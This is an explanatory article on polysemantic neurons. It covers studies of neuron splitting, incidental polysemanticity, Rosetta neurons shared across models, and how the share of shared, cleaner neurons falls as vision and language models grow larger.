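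Mixing also depends on how rare the concepts are. In one toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that as features became rarer, neurons went from responding to one feature each to responding to several. When each feature was active in 5–8% of inputs, every neuron responded to several features.

### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as units, and either could improve the network. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed.

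They worked with small classifiers, most of which had one hidden layer. After 25 passes through the training data, when a network had nearly finished learning, they split each hidden neuron into two or four sub-neurons. They divided the neuron's incoming weights among its sub-neurons, so that no two received the same input. For example, eight neurons with 32 inputs each have 256 incoming weights, as do 16 neurons with 16 inputs each. Each sub-neuron also got a copy of the outgoing weights, so they then deleted the smallest weights until the network had as many as before the split. The split network and an unsplit copy then trained for another 25 passes.

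In the main artificial task, the inputs are switches in groups of four, and the correct answer is "yes" if all four switches in at least one group are on. Each group, called a *clause*, stands in for a concept. The table shows a demonstration with eight clauses, for which the researchers extended training to 1,000 passes.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
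| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split so that each clause stays together | 16 | 99.4% |

The best result required knowing the clauses in advance, but even the random split helped. Kong and colleagues explain this by a drop in collisions, where one neuron mixes two clauses. A neuron can fully represent a clause only if it receives all four of its inputs, so it can mix two whole clauses only if it receives all eight. In the original network, every neuron receives every input. For a random split in two, they estimate that the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128.

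A random split also has a drawback, because it can separate the inputs of a clause. With 32 inputs, all four of a clause's inputs land in the same half of a neuron only about one time in ten, so after a random split of eight neurons, about 43% of clauses would have no neuron that receives all their inputs. This probably explains much of the gap between the two kinds of split. By Kong and colleagues' formula, the original layer would need about 41 neurons for a 95% chance that every clause kept at least one such neuron.

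The researchers measured mixing by total capacity, using the formula above, and by the average cosine similarity between neurons' weights. The table shows the results for networks that started with eight neurons.

| Measure | Clauses | Original | Random split | Clause split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 8 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Total capacity | 32 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 8 | 0.291 | 0.171 | 0.150 |
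| Cosine similarity | 32 | 0.262 | 0.108 | 0.105 |

With 32 clauses, the original network used 7.7 of its 8 possible units of capacity, so it was short of neurons, as the capacity argument requires. With eight clauses, it used only half of its capacity. Eight neurons are enough for that task, because a neuron with equal positive weights for a clause's four inputs and a suitable negative bias can detect the clause by itself. The original network's accuracy was therefore poor because training failed to find this solution. Splitting the neurons helped by making a clean solution easier to find rather than by relieving a shortage.

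The fall in cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting neurons lowers similarity even before any further training. Sub-neurons from the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero. When neurons are split randomly in two, sub-neurons from different neurons share only about half their inputs, which roughly halves their similarity.

### Gains in image classifiers

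Kong and colleagues also split neurons in image classifiers. Some received features from a frozen CLIP model, and others received the output of convolutional layers that trained along with them. The table compares the original networks with randomly split ones.

| Images | Neurons before the split | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
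| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frozen CLIP features | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, frozen CLIP features | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional layers | 8 | 14.1% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional layers | 128 | 59.7% | 60.0% |

The gains were large only in extremely narrow layers, some of which had barely learned. With four neurons after the convolutional layers, the original network stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance level for 100 classes. In that case, the split fixed a failed training run, so the result is weak evidence about mixing in a network that works.

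A better test of the capacity argument varied the number of classes. In a layer of ten neurons given CLIP features, a random split raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for 40 classes and 5.9 points for 100. With 25 neurons, the gains were about 0.2 and 0.9 points. Splitting helped most when there were many classes and few neurons, which is consistent with the capacity argument.

The researchers also tested a control with the same number of neurons and weights, in which each sub-neuron received a random set of inputs that could overlap with the others'. Starting from four neurons, the control scored 51.0%, about the same as the proper split's 50.9%. Starting from 32, it scored 76.0%, slightly below the original network's 76.4%, while the proper split scored 77.1%. So in all but the narrowest layers, both the number of neurons and how the weights are divided among them matter.

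This limits what the experiment implies about ordinary widening, which gives each new unit all the inputs, so the unit can still mix concepts. Kong and colleagues also split only fully connected neurons, not convolutional channels, and did not check whether the neurons in their image classifiers matched concepts that people can name. When they split neurons, they tried to keep related inputs together. In networks with fixed inputs, such as the CLIP features, this worked about as well as a random split, so they had probably not found the groups of inputs that belong to single concepts. With trained convolutional layers, it worked much better than a random split in some very narrow layers. For example, a CIFAR-100 network that started with eight neurons, each with 512 inputs, reached 42.3% accuracy when related inputs stayed together and 14.9% after a random split.

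### Mixing with neurons to spare

A network can also mix concepts in one neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each concept its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this *incidental polysemanticity* because it results from chance at the start of training.

They studied a toy model that encodes n features in m neurons, where m is at least as large as n, and then reconstructs the features. Each input contains only one feature. Every feature starts with a random weight for each neuron, and training then changes the size of each weight in proportion to

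(1 − ‖w‖²) · |wₖ| − λ

Here wₖ is the feature's weight for neuron k, ‖w‖ is the length of the feature's weight vector, and λ is the strength of a penalty on activations. The first term strengthens the feature's representation and is larger for larger weights. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount.

Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for three neurons, and λ is 0.07. The squared length is 0.83, so the first term is 0.17 times each weight. The changes are proportional to +0.049, +0.015 and −0.019, so the two larger weights grow while the smallest shrinks. As the length approaches 1, the first term weakens and the middle weight also starts to shrink. Eventually the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

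Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with a probability of 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, each feature interferes with the reconstruction of the other, and training drives the weaker one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the two features can share the neuron without error, as in the earlier example in which a dog raised a unit's value and a lamp lowered it, so the neuron stays mixed. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

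n² / (4m)

With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 mixed neurons, or a quarter of the layer. With 4,096 neurons, it gives four, or 0.1% of the layer. The researchers trained models across this range, and the results agreed well with the formula.

Widening therefore also reduces incidental mixing, but removing it takes far more neurons than features. For 256 features, the expected number of mixed neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons. A mixed neuron in a wide layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer has too few neurons.

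The toy model makes it unusually easy for features to share a neuron, because two features never appear in the same input and so never cancel each other out. Its hidden neurons also have no ReLU, so a second feature can use a neuron's negative values. Most convolutional channels do have a ReLU, which removes those values. The formula may therefore be a poor guide to the number of mixed channels in an image classifier.

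Shi and colleagues note that the same mechanism appears in trained models and that noise, like the penalty, can preserve the sharing. They add that a collection of neuron labels cannot show how many features a layer represents or how those features' directions are arranged.

### Neurons that recur in different models

If random starting weights determine which concepts share a neuron, the combinations should differ between separately trained networks. But a neuron devoted to one common concept is likely to have a counterpart in another network. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for such counterparts and named them after the Rosetta Stone, which bears the same text in three scripts.

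They examined eight models, including three versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. One version was trained on ImageNet's labels, one on images alone, and one on images with text. The other five models were two vision transformers and three image generators.

The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images and ran these through the other models. They compared each of the generator's channels with each channel of another model. For each pair, they enlarged the smaller activation map to match the larger and calculated the correlation between the two over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each channel was among the other's five best matches. This excludes one-sided matches, such as when a vague channel's closest match is a lamp channel that has much better matches elsewhere.

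To find concepts shared by several models, the researchers kept the generator channels that had a match in every model and grouped those that seemed to duplicate each other. This typically left about 50 concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish, the concepts included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone.

The method needs no labelled images, so it can find concepts that are missing from Network Dissection's vocabulary. The results show that some channels in convolutional networks are not accidents of one training run. However, a shared channel need not have an obvious name. The researchers generated other images that activated a channel that was active on a hat, and found that it responded to red. They did not vary the models' width, so they could not tell whether wider networks share more channels.

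### How the number of shared neurons grows

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted Rosetta neurons in transformers of different sizes. A neuron here is one value in the fully connected layers inside a transformer's blocks. These layers process each image patch separately, so each neuron still has an activation map.

The vision models came from three families, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. They ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. The researchers paired each model with an image generator of similar size and ran 50,000 generated images through both. They counted only pairs of neurons that were each other's single best match, a stricter rule than in 2023.

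The number of shared neurons R grew with the number of neurons N as

R = c · Nᵃ

where c is a constant that depends on the models, and the exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent of 1 would mean that the share of neurons with a match stayed the same. At 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has 15^0.6 ≈ 5 times as many shared ones, so their share falls to about a third of what it was. Over the range from 0.5 to 0.7, the share falls to between 26% and 44% of its original value.

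The curves fit the counts very closely, but each is based on only three to five model sizes. The fits are good evidence that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total, but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

Larger models offer more candidates for a match, so the researchers checked whether this alone could explain the growth in matches. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. When the researchers shuffled the inputs, so that the two models were responding to different things, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Matches based on generated images also agreed fairly well with those based on real ones.

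The most controlled comparison used Pythia, a family of language models all trained with the same recipe. Dravid and colleagues compared two copies of each size that started from different random weights.

| Neurons in each model | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
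| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent was 0.68 and had settled at about this value after roughly a sixth of training. All the models had seen the same amount of text, so more training in the larger models cannot explain the result.

Redundant neurons could lower the share without any increase in mixing. Suppose two models each have three nearly identical neurons that detect lamps, and small random differences decide which pairs correlate best. On average, only 1.8 pairs out of a possible three will be each other's best match. The researchers partly addressed this by accepting pairs that were among each other's several best matches. They found more pairs, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1, so redundancy is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

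### Cleaner shared neurons and a more mixed remainder

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether each shared neuron responds to a single visual feature. For each neuron, they showed GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, the 20 pictures that activated the neuron most, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether one feature explained all 20. The instructions allowed textures and other patterns that are hard to name, so a "yes" does not mean that the neuron matches a word.

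The researchers tested five sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size. As OpenCLIP models became larger, GPT-5.4 judged more of the shared neurons to have a single subject and fewer of the others. The researchers found the same pattern in DINOv2 and in the image generators. They call this growing split the *neuron polarization effect*.

Selection could explain part of the rise. If matching picks out the clearest neurons, and these make up a smaller share of a larger model, their average clarity will rise even if neurons in general are no clearer. But the average for unmatched neurons should then rise too, because they would include some that were clear enough to be matched in a smaller model. That average fell, so selection cannot be the only cause.

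GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. The researchers tested it by showing it the top 20 images for randomly chosen neurons and asking which of ten new images would also activate each neuron. It was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because five of the new images ranked just below the top 20 and the other five came from the bottom half. The test used only the smallest OpenCLIP model, so it does not show whether GPT-5.4 is equally reliable for models of every size.

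A second measure, *excess kurtosis*, did not require a judge. It is high when a neuron stays near its average value for most inputs but moves far from it for a few. It rose with model size among shared neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly among the others. This supports the split between the two groups, although a neuron that responds strongly to two unrelated, rare things would also have high excess kurtosis.

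With such a split, a larger model would have more clear neurons, but they would make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a model has 40,000 neurons, of which 4,000 are shared, and that 80% of the shared neurons and 50% of the rest are clear. Suppose a larger model has 600,000 neurons, of which 20,000 are shared, and that 90% of the shared neurons and 40% of the rest are clear. The number of clear neurons rises from 21,200 to 250,000, but their share falls from 53% to 42%, so a neuron picked at random is more likely to be mixed in the larger model.

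### A model of which concepts get their own neuron

To explain both the slow growth and the split, Dravid and colleagues built on the idea that important concepts have first claim on a network's capacity. They ranked concepts by importance, meaning how much each one helps the network to reduce its errors, and assumed that importance falls with rank r as

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

If β is 2, the tenth concept is a hundredth as important as the first.

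Each concept has an *isolation* score s_r, which compares how much the neuron that best represents the concept varies with that concept and how much it varies with everything else. A score of 3 means the concept accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variation. A score of 0 means no single neuron usefully represents the concept, though the layer may still represent it across many neurons.

The model chooses the scores that maximise

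Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r)

subject to a limit on their total:

Σ s_r ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, making a neuron cleaner brings less benefit the cleaner it already is. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.10. κ is a constant, and the budget grows with the number of neurons N because each neuron has a limited amount of variation available for concepts.

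At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every concept that has any, or moving some from one concept to another would improve the total. That value is w_r/(1 + s_r), and setting it equal for all these concepts gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for concepts ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the scores shows that the budget pays for a cutoff that grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of concepts with isolation above any fixed threshold grows at the same rate.

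The table shows this calculation for β = 2 and κ = 1, where the budget reduces to (r₀ − 1)² = N. A concept counts as having its own neuron if its score is at least 3.

| Neurons | Cutoff r₀ | Concepts with their own neuron | As a share of neurons | Isolation of the fifth concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 10 | 5 | 6.2% | 3 |
| 361 | 20 | 10 | 2.8% | 15 |
| 1,521 | 40 | 20 | 1.3% | 63 |

Each row has more than four times as many neurons as the one before, but only twice as many concepts with their own neuron. Some of the extra capacity goes to new concepts, and some makes the neurons for the old concepts purer. For example, the fifth concept's neuron goes from 75% to 98% pure. Most neurons in the larger networks represent mixtures of less important concepts.

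Isolation also determines whether two models share a neuron. If a concept has the same score s in both models, and they mix the remaining concepts in unrelated ways, the correlation between its two neurons is s/(1 + s). That is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.94 for a score of 15, but only 0.33 for a score of 0.5. Matching neurons across models therefore favours those that isolate a concept well, and it doesn't require knowing what they respond to.

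The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure the importance of concepts independently, so this correspondence does not test the formula. They also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulation therefore shows that their matching method can detect such a pattern, but it does not show that training produces one.

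The split between clean and mixed neurons is a better test, as are two findings from language models. If shared neurons represent the most important concepts, removing them should be especially harmful. In a Pythia model with 36,864 neurons, removing the 2,672 shared neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. The theoretical model also implies that larger networks should have clean neurons for rarer subjects, and shared neurons in larger Pythia models did respond more often to computer code and mathematics.

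The model depends heavily on the assumption that concepts outnumber neurons, however many neurons there are. This is plausible for networks trained on huge and varied collections of text or images, but less so for a small classifier. If the list of useful concepts were limited, the cutoff would eventually reach the end of it as neurons were added, and the number of concepts with their own neuron would stop growing, which would resemble the plateau in the widened AlexNets.

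### From larger transformers to wider convolutional layers

The larger transformers differ from the smaller ones in depth as well as width. For example, the Pythia model with 98,304 neurons has twice as many layers as the one with 36,864, but each layer is only a third wider. The vision models also differ in their training, and the researchers matched them with generators from different families at different sizes. The share of shared neurons falls as models get larger, but width may therefore explain only part of the decline.

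This may also be why the result differs from the theory behind μP, which concerns widening alone and suggests that the share of detectors stays constant. A neuron can also be a clear detector without counting as shared, for example if it helps a model to recognise images but has no counterpart in the generator.

In the DINOv3 family of vision models, the number of shared neurons neither rose nor fell consistently with size, although the earlier DINOv2 models followed the trend. DINOv3's training includes a constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how the neurons organise features. They did not test this explanation, but the exception shows that adding neurons does not produce the same pattern under every training method.
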